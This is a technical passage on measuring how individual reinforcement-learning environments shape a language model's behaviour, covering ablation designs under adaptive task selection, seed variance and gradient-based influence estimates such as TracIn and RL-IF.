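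Published comparisons of training domains hold different quantities fixed. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trained one model only on reasoning tasks and another on a mixture that included general tasks, each for 450 steps with the same batch size. The reasoning-only model did about as well on reasoning tests and 13.3% worse on general ones. With steps matched, it also had more practice at reasoning, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing general tasks with reasoning tasks rather than only removing them. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed the number of training prompts while varying their domain and the reward, so the length of the attempts could still differ.

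Some selection rules also use compute outside the training batch. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (Pant, Tonmoy and Fu, 2026) used a controller that tested the policy on 400 held-out problems every 100 steps, then adjusted the pace of an easy-to-hard schedule. One run with the controller took 12.9 hours, against 11.5 with a fixed schedule, although both had the same training rollouts. Kang and colleagues avoided this kind of difference by running the same diagnostic tests under uniform sampling as under their adaptive rule.

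Closer matching is not always better, because an investigator who matches everything that an environment changes may have little left to measure. *From Acting to Learning* (2026), which concerns agents that learn from stored experience, compared two ways of choosing the training records. It first matched the tasks at every position, then also matched the type of action. The second restriction left only about 66% of the difference in selection score between the two arms in one dataset and 40% in the other.

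For the total effect, the budget should be the one the developer will hold fixed in the next run. For the direct effect, it makes more sense to keep the other environments' original number of groups at each step and let the batch shrink. This preserves the timing of their tasks as well as the totals, whereas stopping at step 42 would also cut the learning-rate schedule short.

### Six designs

| Design | Effect it measures | Cost |
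|---|---|---|
| Retrain with selection free | Total effect | One ordinary run per seed |
| Impose the logged schedule on the other environments | Direct effect at the original schedule | A full log, and two runs per seed, with and without the environment |
| Keep the environment in selection but mask its updates | Effect of learning from the environment, while it still competes for places | One run per seed, including attempts that teach nothing |
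| Substitute a neutral environment | Effect of the environment compared with the substitute | Building and calibrating the substitute, then one run per seed |
| Fix every environment's trained share | Direct effect at the chosen shares, with tasks inside each environment still free to change | Two runs per seed, with more attempts per batch |
| Switch selection off in both runs | Effect in a training process without selection | Two runs per seed, often with weaker learning |

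Retraining without the environment while letting the curriculum and pass-rate filter keep choosing tasks needs no changes to the training system, so it's the natural choice for a developer deciding whether to drop the environment. The other methods need more care.

To mask an environment's updates, the investigator sets the advantages of its attempts to zero after the filter has run. The investigator must also remove any other loss on those attempts, such as a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The environment still takes up places in the batch, but the number may change. Suppose the policy reaches a pass rate of 0.5 on A only because it trains on A, and would otherwise stay at 0.05. With A masked, A's groups fall from 297 per batch to about 163, and C's rise from 45 to about 72. Masking therefore removes only part of the change in selection.

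A substitute environment can fill the removed environment's places in training more reliably. The best substitute is often the same environment with only the suspect part of the reward deleted, because its tasks and answer lengths stay the same. Its pass rates may still shift, which can change its share of the tasks trained on, so the investigator should check that share throughout the run. No real environment is neutral in every respect, and a substitute that teaches a new skill can itself change the behavior.

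Another option is to reward each attempt at random, with a probability equal to the task's logged pass rate. Mixed groups then occur about as often as they did in the original run, and the reward favors no kind of attempt on average. The random rewards add noise to the updates, and GRPO's limits on each change may cause some of that noise to shift the model in a consistent direction. A constant reward would not work because the filter would discard every group.

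Switching selection off requires a new baseline, because the original run had selection on. The investigator should first check whether the behavior appears in that baseline. If it doesn't, removing the environment can reveal little about the original case, although the behavior's absence suggests that selection, or the stronger training that came with it, mattered. Some coupling between environments remains even with selection off, because groups with uniform rewards still have zero advantage and the optimizer still rescales the updates.

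### Why a logged schedule does not fix the gradient

An imposed schedule presents tasks from the other environments at the steps recorded in the log, and the new policy generates its own attempts. For environments that generate their own problems, the log has to contain those problems, because a different difficulty setting would produce different ones.

The same listed tasks contribute differently to training once the policy has changed. The changed policy may pass all of its attempts at a task or fail all of them, and the rewards from that group of attempts then provide no gradient.

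Much of this loss can occur even if the policy has not changed. C's pass rate is only 0.02, and its 45 groups entered each batch because each happened to include at least one success. If the same policy attempted those 45 tasks again, only about 7 groups would include a success. B's mixed groups would fall from 170 to about 97. Someone who compared this run with the original might blame the missing environment for a loss that came from replaying a list of tasks that had passed the filter by luck. In real environments the loss is likely to be smaller for hard tasks, because the filter tends to admit the easier ones among them.

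It is better to hold fixed the full list of candidate tasks, including those whose groups the filter discarded, and to switch refilling off. C then has about 299 candidate groups per step, of which about 45 are mixed if its pass rate has not changed. If the removal changes the pass rate, the number of mixed groups also changes, and that change is part of the direct effect.

The investigator should also run the imposed list with the environment still included, using fresh attempts. This is the proper baseline for the run without the environment, because neither run's schedule adapts to its own policy. Sampling more attempts until every listed group contains both passes and failures would be a poor remedy. It would overrepresent rare successes, and at a pass rate of 0.002 it would take an average of about 63 groups of eight attempts to get one such group.

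An imposed schedule can also make training fail. *DreamingGoose* (2026) converts one type of language model into another by making the training tasks harder over time. Three seeds scored 0.00, 0.00 and 0.55 when the difficulty rose on a fixed schedule, and 0.97, 0.98 and 0.97 when it rose only as the model progressed. This was distillation rather than reinforcement learning, but removing an environment that teaches a basic skill could cause the same problem, because the policy might then fail most of a schedule that the original policy could follow. The measured direct effect would be real, but it would mostly reflect a general failure to learn.

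### Fixing the shares in practice

Large training runs already use fixed shares for reasons unrelated to attribution. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a language model that trained on mathematics, code, tool use and other domains, with 128 tasks per step and a fixed ratio of domains in every batch. Within each domain, the system chose tasks by pass rates measured before reinforcement learning began, aiming for easy tasks early in training and steadily harder ones later.

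This arrangement is very useful for an ablation because removing an environment cannot alter the first curriculum if both runs start from the same model. The pass rates behind that curriculum already exist. NVIDIA used the same property to compare its curriculum with random sampling at identical domain ratios, so the domain mixture could not explain the difference.

Removing an environment can also affect which tasks are chosen later in training. When progress levelled off, the developers measured the pass rates again with the best model so far, which had trained on every environment, and built a new curriculum from them. A run without one of the environments would produce different pass rates and might level off at a different time, so the remaining domains would supply different tasks, though in the same proportions. To prevent this, an investigator could use the original run's second set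 of pass rates in both runs and introduce it at the same step as in the original.

Fixed shares also force the system to reuse tasks from small environments. *Nemotron 3 Nano* had 690 tasks in its workplace assistant environment and 135,000 multiple-choice questions. If each environment had 10 places per batch, the workplace tasks would repeat every 69 steps and the questions every 13,500. With this repetition, the policy may learn to solve the workplace tasks every time, and that environment would then keep its places in the batch but supply no reward signal.

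In *RISED*, Wang and colleagues generated 128 groups of eight attempts at each step and kept 64 groups, with an equal quota for each environment. Over a run of 1,000 steps, all eight attempts received the same reward in 62.9% of the candidate groups, and the fraction was similar among the selected groups. At each step, then, rewards differed within only about 24 of the 64 selected groups, which contained about 190 of the 1,024 attempts generated. The method gets some use from the other selected groups by training the policy to imitate a copy of itself that sees descriptions of good behavior.

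The quotas also don't stop one environment from affecting which groups are chosen from another. A second language model labels each attempt with behaviors from a fixed list, such as revising a plan after a failure. A group scores highly if its labels resemble those of the whole candidate pool but differ from those of the groups already chosen. Removing the shopping environment would change both the pool and the groups already chosen. The household environment could then supply different groups in each batch even if its quota and the policy stayed the same.

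The same experiments also compared free and fixed shares. Both rules chose the 64 groups with the most varied rewards, but the free-share rule chose from the whole pool, while the fixed-share rule chose from each environment in turn.

| Model and rule | Household tasks | Shopping | Databases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, free shares | 77.1% | 24.8% | 55.0% | 52.3% |
| 3 billion, fixed shares | 80.5% | 22.6% | 55.7% | 53.0% |
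| 4 billion, free shares | 82.1% | 29.4% | 56.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion, fixed shares | 88.1% | 27.9% | 55.7% | 57.3% |

Both models did better on household tasks and worse on shopping when the shares were fixed. Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so the results are weak evidence about any one environment. But they do suggest that fixing the shares for an ablation may produce a somewhat different model from the one that showed the behavior.

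### Leave-one-out runs without a selection rule

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment on removing environments. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four text games: guessing a number, Hangman, changing one word into another one letter at a time, and a "secretary" game in which the player must pick the best of 20 candidates shown in sequence. Each attempt consisted of ten rounds that shared a hidden pattern, such as secret numbers that always came from the same small set. One run used all four games, and four other runs each left one out. The system drew tasks at random rather than selecting them by pass rate.

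The full run lasted about 850 steps and the others about 650. At 32 tasks per step, each game supplied about 6,800 tasks in the full run and 6,900 in the shorter ones, assuming the games came up equally often. The design thus keeps practice on each remaining game almost constant while total training falls.

| Game | Before training | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
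| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

The scores are total rewards over ten rounds, with a maximum of about 10. Mittal and colleagues compare the leave-one-out models with the untrained one to test whether skill transfers to a new game, and they report an average gain of 14%. Comparing the last two columns is a better way to find out what each game contributed. Training on the other three games produced 25% of the full run's gain on Hangman, 12 to 13% on number guessing and word ladder, and 2% on the secretary game, so most of the improvement at each game came from training on that game.

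Each leave-one-out model was tested only on the game it had missed, so the results don't show whether removing Hangman made the model worse at word ladder. Investigations of unexpected behavior are usually about this kind of cross-task effect. Measuring it would only require testing the existing models on the other games. The four removals used about 270 GPU-hours in total.

Each removal appears to have used a single seed. In another experiment on these games, the researchers trained twelve models and reported standard errors of 0.02 to 0.15 points over sets of six, which correspond to standard deviations between runs of up to about 0.37 points. Those scores average all four games, and single-game scores probably vary more. The 0.08-point gain on the secretary game is therefore indistinguishable from zero.

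### A two-by-two example

In a hypothetical case, a model shows an unwanted habit in 20% of its answers, and an investigator suspects one environment. The investigator trains with and without that environment under two schedules for the other environments, the original and the one the selection rule produces after the removal.

| | Original schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Environment in | 20% | 30% |
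| Environment out | 14% | 26% |

Under either schedule, the habit is less common without the environment, so the environment's own tasks encourage it. Ordinary retraining compares the top left cell with the bottom right, where the habit is 6 points more common, and this makes the environment seem to suppress the habit. The increase occurs because the selection rule replaces the environment's tasks with others that encourage the habit more.

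The total effect of +6 can be split in two ways, depending on which change we make first. If we remove the environment and then change the schedule, the direct effect is −6 and the selection-mediated effect is +12. If we change the schedule first, the direct effect is −4 and the selection-mediated effect is +10.

The two orders differ because removing the environment lowers the habit by 6 points under the original schedule but by only 4 under the new one, an interaction of 2 points. This may be because the new tasks already teach much of the habit, which leaves the environment less to add. Both splits are equally correct, but they measure slightly different things. The first measures the environment's effect in the run that took place.

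A clear report gives all four rates with their uncertainties, the order used for the split, and the interaction. For example, it might state that removing the environment with the schedule fixed lowered the habit from 20% to 14%, and that letting selection respond then raised it to 26%. Averaging the two orders gives −5 and +11 points, which also sum to +6, but no experiment produces those numbers directly. Percentages of the total are worse, since the selection-mediated effect here (+12 points) would be 200% of the total (+6 points).

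The run that keeps the environment under the new schedule needs an oversized batch. In the example of A, B and C, it would add A's 297 groups to a full batch of 512, making 809, while the run without A under the original schedule would have only 215. If the system averages the loss over the batch, the weight of each group from C depends on the batch size. Dividing by the same fixed number in all four runs only partly corrects this, because the optimizer rescales the updates. The investigator should therefore log the size of the updates and, if they differ greatly between runs, repeat the comparison with an adjusted learning rate.

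No published study appears to have compared free and fixed schedules after removing an environment. The closest experiments change the schedule but keep every environment. Pant and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed schedules on Countdown puzzles of four difficulty levels. Kang and colleagues devoted 70% of training to targeted practice and varied only the rule for choosing targets. After 100 updates, targeting the policy's current weaknesses earned 10% more than targeting its initial ones and 14% more than random targets. This is good evidence that the choice of tasks matters even when the share of targeted practice is fixed, but neither experiment can show how much of an environment's effect comes from its influence on which tasks are chosen.

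### Seeds and variation between runs

Pant and colleagues showed how unstable such training can be. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three kinds of schedule and four random seeds, and reported its accuracy on the puzzles.

| Schedule | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 43.2% | 47.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 26.4% |
| Fixed, easy to hard | 44.5% | 41.9% | 19.2% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
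| Adaptive | 45.8% | 58.9% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 42.4% |

Runs of plain GRPO either worked or collapsed, so their mean doesn't match any actual run. An investigator should report every run, and when results cluster like this, the fraction of runs that show the behavior is more useful than the mean. A difference measured with few seeds can also have the wrong sign. *DreamingGoose* describes a synthetic test in which a difference found with two seeds reversed when ten were used.

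Comparing runs that share a seed can remove much of the noise. Across four seeds, the adaptive schedule beat the fixed one by 1.3, 17.0, 5.9 and 5.6 points. Pairing the runs by seed reduces the standard error of the average difference from 9.0 points to 3.4. With this much variation, an experiment would need roughly 70 unpaired runs per condition, or about 10 pairs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points. These estimates are rough because four seeds are too few to measure the variation precisely.

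Pairing runs with and without an environment works only if they share their random choices. If all environments draw from one stream of random numbers, deleting an environment shifts every later draw, so the two runs soon make different random choices even with the same seed. Each environment should therefore have its own stream.

The schedule also varies by chance between seeds. In the Countdown experiment, the adaptive rule moved faster toward hard puzzles on three seeds, but on the fourth it stayed near the standard pace and mixed in a wider range of difficulties. An ablation that imposes a single logged schedule therefore measures the direct effect only for that schedule. Logging each seed's schedule and imposing it on the matching run gives the average direct effect over the schedules that the rule tends to produce.

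Separating the effects takes more runs than measuring the total. If a habit varies between unpaired runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, four runs in each cell give a standard error of 2.1 points for the total effect and 3.0 for the interaction. It would take 36 runs per cell, or 144 in all, for the 2-point interaction in the invented example to be twice its standard error. The estimates of the direct and selection-mediated effects share a cell, so an error in that cell shifts them in opposite directions. If that cell came out as 12% instead of 14%, the direct effect would look like −8 points and the selection-mediated effect like +14.

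Testing each model on more prompts does not reduce the variation between runs. A rate of 20% measured on 1,000 prompts already has a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points.

### Pairs, random subsets and small models

Removing one environment at a time can miss a cause that several environments share. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) trained a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from eight domains, then scored it on an introspection test as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. With all eight domains, the score was 14.4 points. Removing multilingual data lowered it to 8.3, but removing any other single domain left at least 11.1, with stated uncertainties of about 2 points. Training on multilingual data alone gave 14.9, about the same as training on all eight domains. Training on code alone gave 8.3, although removing code from the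 full set lowered the score by only 0.2. The training pairs were fixed, so a selection rule did not cause this redundancy.

Removing an environment shows what the mixture loses without it. Training on that environment alone is a useful complement because it shows what the environment can teach by itself. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) uses single-domain training to study transfer between mathematics, code and puzzles. When a selection rule chooses the tasks, though, an environment trained alone gets every place in the batch, so its effect can be much larger than in the mixture.

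Testing every pair soon becomes impossible, since a run with 21 environments has 210 pairs and one with 147 has 10,731. The pairs to test first are those whose rewards could favor the same habit and those that compete most strongly for places. Pairs that teach related skills are also worth testing. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that domains generally interfered little with one another in reinforcement learning, and that reasoning-heavy domains helped each other.

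Removing random subsets of environments can give more precise estimates of each one's effect than removing one at a time, with the same number of runs. Suppose an investigator has 21 environments and can do 42 runs. Removing each environment alone in two runs gives a standard error of at least 0.71σ per environment, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If each run instead omits a random fifth of the environments, in a balanced plan, every run provides evidence about all of them. Regressing the behavior on which environments were present then gives a standard error of roughly σ/√(m·p(1 − p)) for each environment, where m is the number of runs and p is the fraction omitted. With m = 42 and p = 0.2, that is 0.39σ.

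Each regression coefficient, however, measures an environment's average effect in mixtures that also lack about four others, not its effect in the full mixture. With those others missing, more places are free and competition differs from the full run. The effects may also not be additive. Random subsets are best for finding environments that may cause the behavior. The investigator can then remove these from the full mixture, alone or in pairs.

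Small models make all of these designs practical, but model size affects how many groups a filter admits, as Yoo and colleagues found, and so changes the competition for places. Before relying on a small model, an investigator should check that it shows the behavior and that each environment's trained share is similar to its share in the full run. If the shares differ, switching to easier or harder tasks may bring them closer. The investigator also needs to remove at least one environment at full size, because a small model can have the right shares and still learn different things from the tasks.

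A full-size experiment needs less compute if it starts from a checkpoint saved partway through the original model's training and removes the environment from that point on. This measures only the environment's effect on later training. If the model learned the behavior before the checkpoint, removing the environment may change nothing, even if that environment caused the behavior.

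## Estimating an environment's influence without retraining

Most investigators cannot afford dozens of training runs, so they may want to estimate an environment's influence from the existing run. Gradient-based attribution can do this, and it can score every logged attempt. It requires saved parameters as well as the log of attempts.

### Gradients as a measure of influence

The method starts with a number f(θ) that measures the behavior in a model with parameters θ. For a model that slips into English, f could be the log-probability of an English answer to a question in Hindi. The gradient ∇f is the direction in parameter space in which f rises fastest.

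Training on a sample z moves the parameters by η·g(z), where η is the learning rate and g(z) is the direction of the update. If the step is small, f changes by about

η · ⟨∇f(θ), g(z)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. A toy two-parameter model might have ∇f = (2, −1) and η = 0.01. A sample with g = (0.5, 0.2) then has an inner product of 0.8 and raises f by 0.008. A sample with g = (0.1, 0.6) has an inner product of −0.4 and lowers f by 0.004.

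The TracIn method adds up these contributions over all the steps that used the sample. The total includes each step's immediate effect, but not how the step changed later training.

### One training round at a time

Hu and colleagues adapted TracIn to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a forerunner of GRPO that usually computes advantages with a value function. Training proceeds in rounds, each of which collects a buffer of data and then makes several updates on it. The researchers scored the influence of each record in the buffer, meaning one action in one state, on two targets. The first was the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state. The second was a proxy for total reward, calculated by averaging the log-probabilities of actions, weighted by their advantages.

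In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a frozen grid to reach a goal, the most harmful records had inaccurate advantages, often with the wrong sign, so bad moves received credit and good moves received blame. In a driving game, Hu and colleagues followed an agent as it learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records paired that action with a positive advantage, regardless of the traffic. Later they came from similar traffic situations, and near the end most influence scores were close to zero and mostly noise. Scores from the final checkpoint could therefore miss an environment that taught a behavior early on.

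The scores are informative. When Hu and colleagues dropped records with negative scores in each round, training needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO, whereas dropping records at random made training worse. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses a similar filter to train language models with PPO.

Hu and colleagues limit their influence scores to a single round of training because the updated policy then collects new data by random sampling, which ordinary differentiation cannot pass through. They acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. Task selection also happens between rounds, so a one-round score omits any effect an environment has by changing which tasks are selected.

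An influence estimate based on a single round can have the wrong sign. In a lunar-landing game, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful in their own round but improved the agent over several rounds.

### Following a removal into later rounds

The RL-IF method estimates Δ, how far the parameters would have drifted from the original run if one record had been missing. Δ changes in three ways.

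**The removal.** Each update subtracts η/b times the sum of the loss gradients in a minibatch of b records. Leaving out record z means not subtracting its part, so the displacement starts at

Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(z)

where ℓ is the loss.

**The optimization effect.** The next update computes its gradients at slightly different parameters. To first order, those gradients differ by HΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, summed over the minibatch. The displacement becomes AΔ, with

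A = I − (η/b) H

and I the identity matrix. In a direction where the loss curves upward, later training pulls the two runs back together. Where it curves downward, they move apart.

**The sampling effect.** From the next round on, a displaced policy collects the data. Let Δ₀ be the displacement at the start of the round. The probability P(x) of collecting record x then changes by a fraction of about ⟨∇log P(x), Δ₀⟩. A record that becomes 2% more likely counts for 2% more in the average update. Adding this up over the minibatch gives BΔ₀, with

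B = −(η/b) Σₓ ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ

Together, the displacement after update j of a later round is

Δⱼ = Aⱼ Δⱼ₋₁ + Bⱼ Δ₀

B is zero in the round that contained the removed record because the policy had already collected that round's data. The estimated influence is ⟨∇f, Δ⟩ at the end of training. Liu and colleagues run the calculation backwards from the final model. This scores all records in one pass but requires the parameters from every update.

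In practice, ∇log π(a|s), the gradient of the log-probability of action a in state s, replaces ∇log P(x). For a language model, this gradient accounts for the policy's attempt at a task but not for the probability that the task was selected. The general formula can include a selection rule, but this shortcut omits it.

### How well the estimates match retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the estimates by removing data and training again, letting the changed policy collect its own later data. For each of two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, they drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, retrained 32 times without each subset, and repeated everything with three seeds. They computed the rank correlation between the summed scores and the measured effects. On FrozenLake, they removed single records, estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs, and computed an ordinary (Pearson)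 correlation. The table gives means and standard errors.

| Task | TracIn | RL-IF without the sampling term | RL-IF with the sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.192 ± 0.033 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |
| FrozenLake | 0.538 ± 0.165 | 0.461 ± 0.161 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

On the walking robots, the sampling term made no visible difference. The correlations were also low, partly because of noise in the retrained models that no estimator could predict. On FrozenLake, the term raised the correlation by 0.226, but this is only suggestive, since the increase is about 1.4 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. Without the term, RL-IF did no better than TracIn on FrozenLake.

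Liu and colleagues explain the contrast by the learning rate times the sensitivity of the collected data to the policy, divided by the curvature of the loss. This ratio is 0.0092 for FrozenLake, 0.000018 for HalfCheetah and 0.0000005 for Ant. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The FrozenLake experiment used plain gradient descent with a learning rate 50 times higher, while the HalfCheetah and Ant experiments used Adam, an adaptive optimizer that the derivation does not cover.

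### The case that the sampling effect is small

The theoretical argument bounds the difference between the full calculation and one that drops B. Over H later rounds, relative to a bound on the optimization effect, the difference is at most

e^α · H^α − 1

Here α grows with the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the sensitivity of the data to the policy. The bound grows roughly with the logarithm of H when α is small. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sampling effect is often a minor correction, but add that this need not hold everywhere.

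Rege reaches a compatible result for a two-armed bandit. The gap between influence under recollection and average influence under replay shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the bound on the replay influence shrinks only in proportion to it. With small enough steps, replay is therefore a good approximation. The proof requires the probability of each arm to stay above some constant c. With a constant learning rate η, N remaining rounds, and a final measurement that changes no faster than the policy's probability, the gap is at most

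N² η² / (16c³)

Suppose c is 0.25 and η is 0.01. The influence under replay is then at most 0.01. The bound on the gap is 0.0004 with one round remaining and 0.04 with ten, which is too large to guarantee that the gap is smaller than the influence. Language models also give many tokens probabilities far below 0.25, which makes c³ tiny and the bound much looser.

Rege also defines a compromise between replay and recollection. The changed learner influences which data arrive for L more rounds. After that, the data follow their original distribution, although the learner keeps training on them. At L = 0 this is average replay, and when L covers all remaining rounds it is full recollection. The error is at most a sum over the omitted rounds, and each round's term multiplies three quantities:

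- how much of the original change to the learner still remains,
- how strongly the data respond to a change in the learner,
- how much the final result varies with the data.

If the change fades by 10% per round and the other two quantities stay constant, a window of 22 rounds leaves out less than a tenth of the total bound over a long run. This gives a principled reason to treat local methods, such as that of Hu and colleagues, as approximations with a small L. If the change does not fade, any short window could leave out a large part of the bound.

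### Whether this carries over to adaptive task selection

None of the experiments by Liu and colleagues had a selection rule that responded to the policy, so the policy could change only its attempts at the tasks it was given. Each control task was a single game. In a further experiment, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, using prompts filtered once by toxicity and shuffled with a fixed seed.

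The experiments also covered few rounds. The tests on the walking robots covered two, so removing a record could change the data of at most one later round. The FrozenLake test used a horizon of two. Comparisons over up to five rounds kept the later data fixed, which removes the sampling effect. In contrast, a language-model run that collects fresh attempts at each of 400 steps has 400 rounds.

Liu and colleagues' theorem does not close this gap. With α = 0.1, the bound is 18% over two rounds and 101% over 400. The theorem also assumes that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the removal. With a constant rate, the bound compounds. If the sampling effect could add 1% in each round, the total would be at most 2% after two rounds but more than 50 times the optimization bound after 400. An upper bound this loose does not show whether the true effect is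 large or small.

A separate theorem, on the accuracy of RL-IF itself, requires the data distribution to change smoothly with the parameters, meaning that the gradient of log P(x) and its rate of change both stay within fixed limits. Dynamic sampling can meet this condition because the attempts are random. Although a group is either included in a given batch or not, its probability of inclusion changes gradually with the pass rate. The practical version of RL-IF has no term for that probability.

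### The missing term

The admission probability under dynamic sampling is a = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. Its slope is

a′(p) = G · [(1 − p)^(G−1) − p^(G−1)]

With eight attempts per task, the slope of the admission probability is about 6.9 at a pass rate of 0.02, zero at 0.5, and −3.8 at 0.9. On a hard environment, raising the pass rate from 0.02 to 0.03 lifts the admission probability from 0.149 to 0.216, which admits about 45% more groups.

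To see how this enters the update, let ḡᵢ be the average loss gradient of an admitted group from environment i, and sᵢ that environment's trained share. The average gradient of the batch is Σᵢ sᵢḡᵢ. If the policy that collects the data changes slightly, the product rule gives

change in the batch gradient = Σᵢ sᵢ · δḡᵢ + Σᵢ ḡᵢ · δsᵢ

where δ marks a small change. The sum with δḡᵢ covers different attempts within the admitted groups. The sum with δsᵢ is the admission term. Since sᵢ = qᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼaⱼ,

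δsᵢ = sᵢ · (δaᵢ/aᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼ · δaⱼ/aⱼ)

with δaᵢ = a′(pᵢ) · δpᵢ and δpᵢ = ⟨∇pᵢ, Δ₀⟩. Multiplying the admission term by −η gives its contribution to the displacement at each update. The formula treats all tasks in an environment as having the same pass rate. For real environments, the sums run over tasks.

In the earlier example with environments A, B and C, suppose that an update raises C's pass rate from 0.02 to 0.03. C's groups rise from 45 to 62 per batch, while A's fall from 297 to 286 and B's from 170 to 164. C's admitted groups average 1.11 successes instead of 1.07, so nearly all of the change is in their number. C's count would rise even without refilling, because more of its candidate groups would be mixed, but A's and B's counts fall only because of refilling.

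RL-IF can include both sums. Under dynamic sampling, the probability that a group fills a place in the batch is proportional to the probability of all its G attempts, divided by the fraction of candidate groups that are admitted. The full sampling term is therefore −η times the covariance, across admitted groups, between a group's gradient and the summed ∇log π of its attempts. RL-IF as implemented pairs each record only with the probability of its own action, but a group's admission depends on all its attempts. The corrected term uses only admitted groups, so it can be computed even if the system did not log the rejected ones. Nobody appears to have tested it, and it would probably be noisy because it adds the gradients of eight long answers.

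Like the rest of RL-IF, this is a first-order estimate, and it becomes less accurate for changes as large as removing an environment. If C's pass rate rises from 0.02 to 0.10, extrapolating from the slope at 0.02 gives an admission probability of 0.70, but the true value is 0.57.

### Selection rules with a memory

Other rules break RL-IF's assumptions more seriously. RL-IF assumes that the data in a round depend only on the policy at the start of that round, and Δ records only how the parameters change. In the training of Zeng and colleagues, a rule raises an environment's difficulty after a successful check, so later tasks depend on a stored difficulty setting that Δ does not include. In Zhang and Stratos's method, later tasks depend on a stored pool of problems, which Δ also omits.

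Averaged over many runs, even these rules respond smoothly to small changes in pass rate. Under Zhang and Stratos's rule, raising a problem's pass rate from 0.50 to 0.51 raises its chance of permanent removal at one visit only from 3.5% to 4.0%. But in a run where the removal happens, no later batch includes that problem.

A gradient computed along a logged run does not capture how an environment affects which tasks are chosen later. Suppose the policy needed 90 correct answers out of 100 to move up a level and got 89. An infinitesimal change to the parameters leaves the logged count at 89, so the derivative of the difficulty is zero, although a slightly better policy might well have passed. An estimator would have to use the probability of passing the check and follow the run to its end under both outcomes.

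Rege's window of L rounds doesn't solve the problem either. A change to the parameters may fade as training continues, but an increase in difficulty or the removal of a problem lasts until the task-selection rule reverses it, and some rules never do.

### From samples to environments

An environment's score is the sum of the scores of all its attempts over all steps. Each attempt's score must be a raw inner product multiplied by the learning rate at that step. Many methods instead use cosine similarity, which divides out the length of each gradient. This helps when comparing individual samples, but the sum no longer estimates a change in behavior, because a negligible update counts as much as a large one.

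A discarded group scores exactly zero because its gradient is zero. This correctly measures what the policy learned from the group, but discarding it also affects what else the policy trains on. In the earlier example, B lost most of its places to A once the policy had mastered B. The discarded groups from B score zero, and A gets the credit for what the policy learns from A's extra groups, even though some of that credit belongs to the updates that made the policy so good at B.

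The sum also leaves out the places that an environment occupies. Since removing A multiplies the other environments' groups by 1/(1 − s_A), a better estimate of its effect, with I_j as the summed influence of environment j, is

−I_A + [s_A / (1 − s_A)] · Σ_{j≠A} I_j

In the example where each group from C added 0.1 points to an unwanted habit, A's summed influence is zero, so the plain sum predicts no change from removing A. With s_A = 0.58 and I_C = 4.5 points, the corrected formula gives about +6 points, which matches the true total effect. Shares change over a whole run, so the investigator would apply the formula at each step. The correction needs no extra data except the logged shares, but it doesn't account for changes in pass rates after the removal, and it assumes each extra group has the same influence as those already in the batch.

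### Estimates for language models

For language models, generating the attempts is often the slowest step. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 320 seconds to generate one batch and 36 seconds for the forward and backward passes. They therefore reuse attempts that the starting model made before training. To estimate a task's gradient under the current policy, they weight each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting model. A task's score is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the average gradient of a set of validation questions.

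At the start of each phase, Zhu and colleagues' system scores all tasks again and trains on the top 10%. The smallest model reached the same accuracy as with the full dataset in 2.66 times fewer steps, and about 2.2 times faster once scoring time is included. This shows that the scores are useful for choosing data, but the team did not test whether they predict the effect of removing tasks. They also give no theoretical analysis of the error from using old attempts, which should grow as the policy moves away from the starting model.

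The method cannot score tasks that the starting model always passed or always failed, because the old attempts at them give a gradient of zero. Of 47,000 problems, it could score only about 19,000 for the smallest model. A hard environment could therefore have almost no scored tasks and still teach the policy a great deal once some of its tasks became solvable. The method also uses the current policy's gradients to choose tasks, so removing one environment would change which tasks it chooses from the others.

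*Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores only the current batch, so it uses fresh attempts without extra generation. Each sample's score is the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the whole batch. The method adds 1.2% to training time and improved the underlying algorithms by roughly 1 to 6% on reasoning tests that combine images and text. However, the batch gradient is a poor target for attribution, because an environment that fills 58% of the batch largely determines the direction against which every sample is scored. The published error bound and the score also both shrink in proportion to the learning rate, so smaller steps do not guarantee a smaller relative error.

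| Method | Attempts it uses | Target | Later effects it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Current round | An action, or expected reward | None |
| RL-IF | All rounds in a window | Expected reward of the final policy | Later updates and later attempts |
| Zhu and colleagues | Starting model's attempts | Validation questions | None |
| Tan and colleagues | Current batch | The batch itself | None |

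None of the four includes the response of a selection rule.

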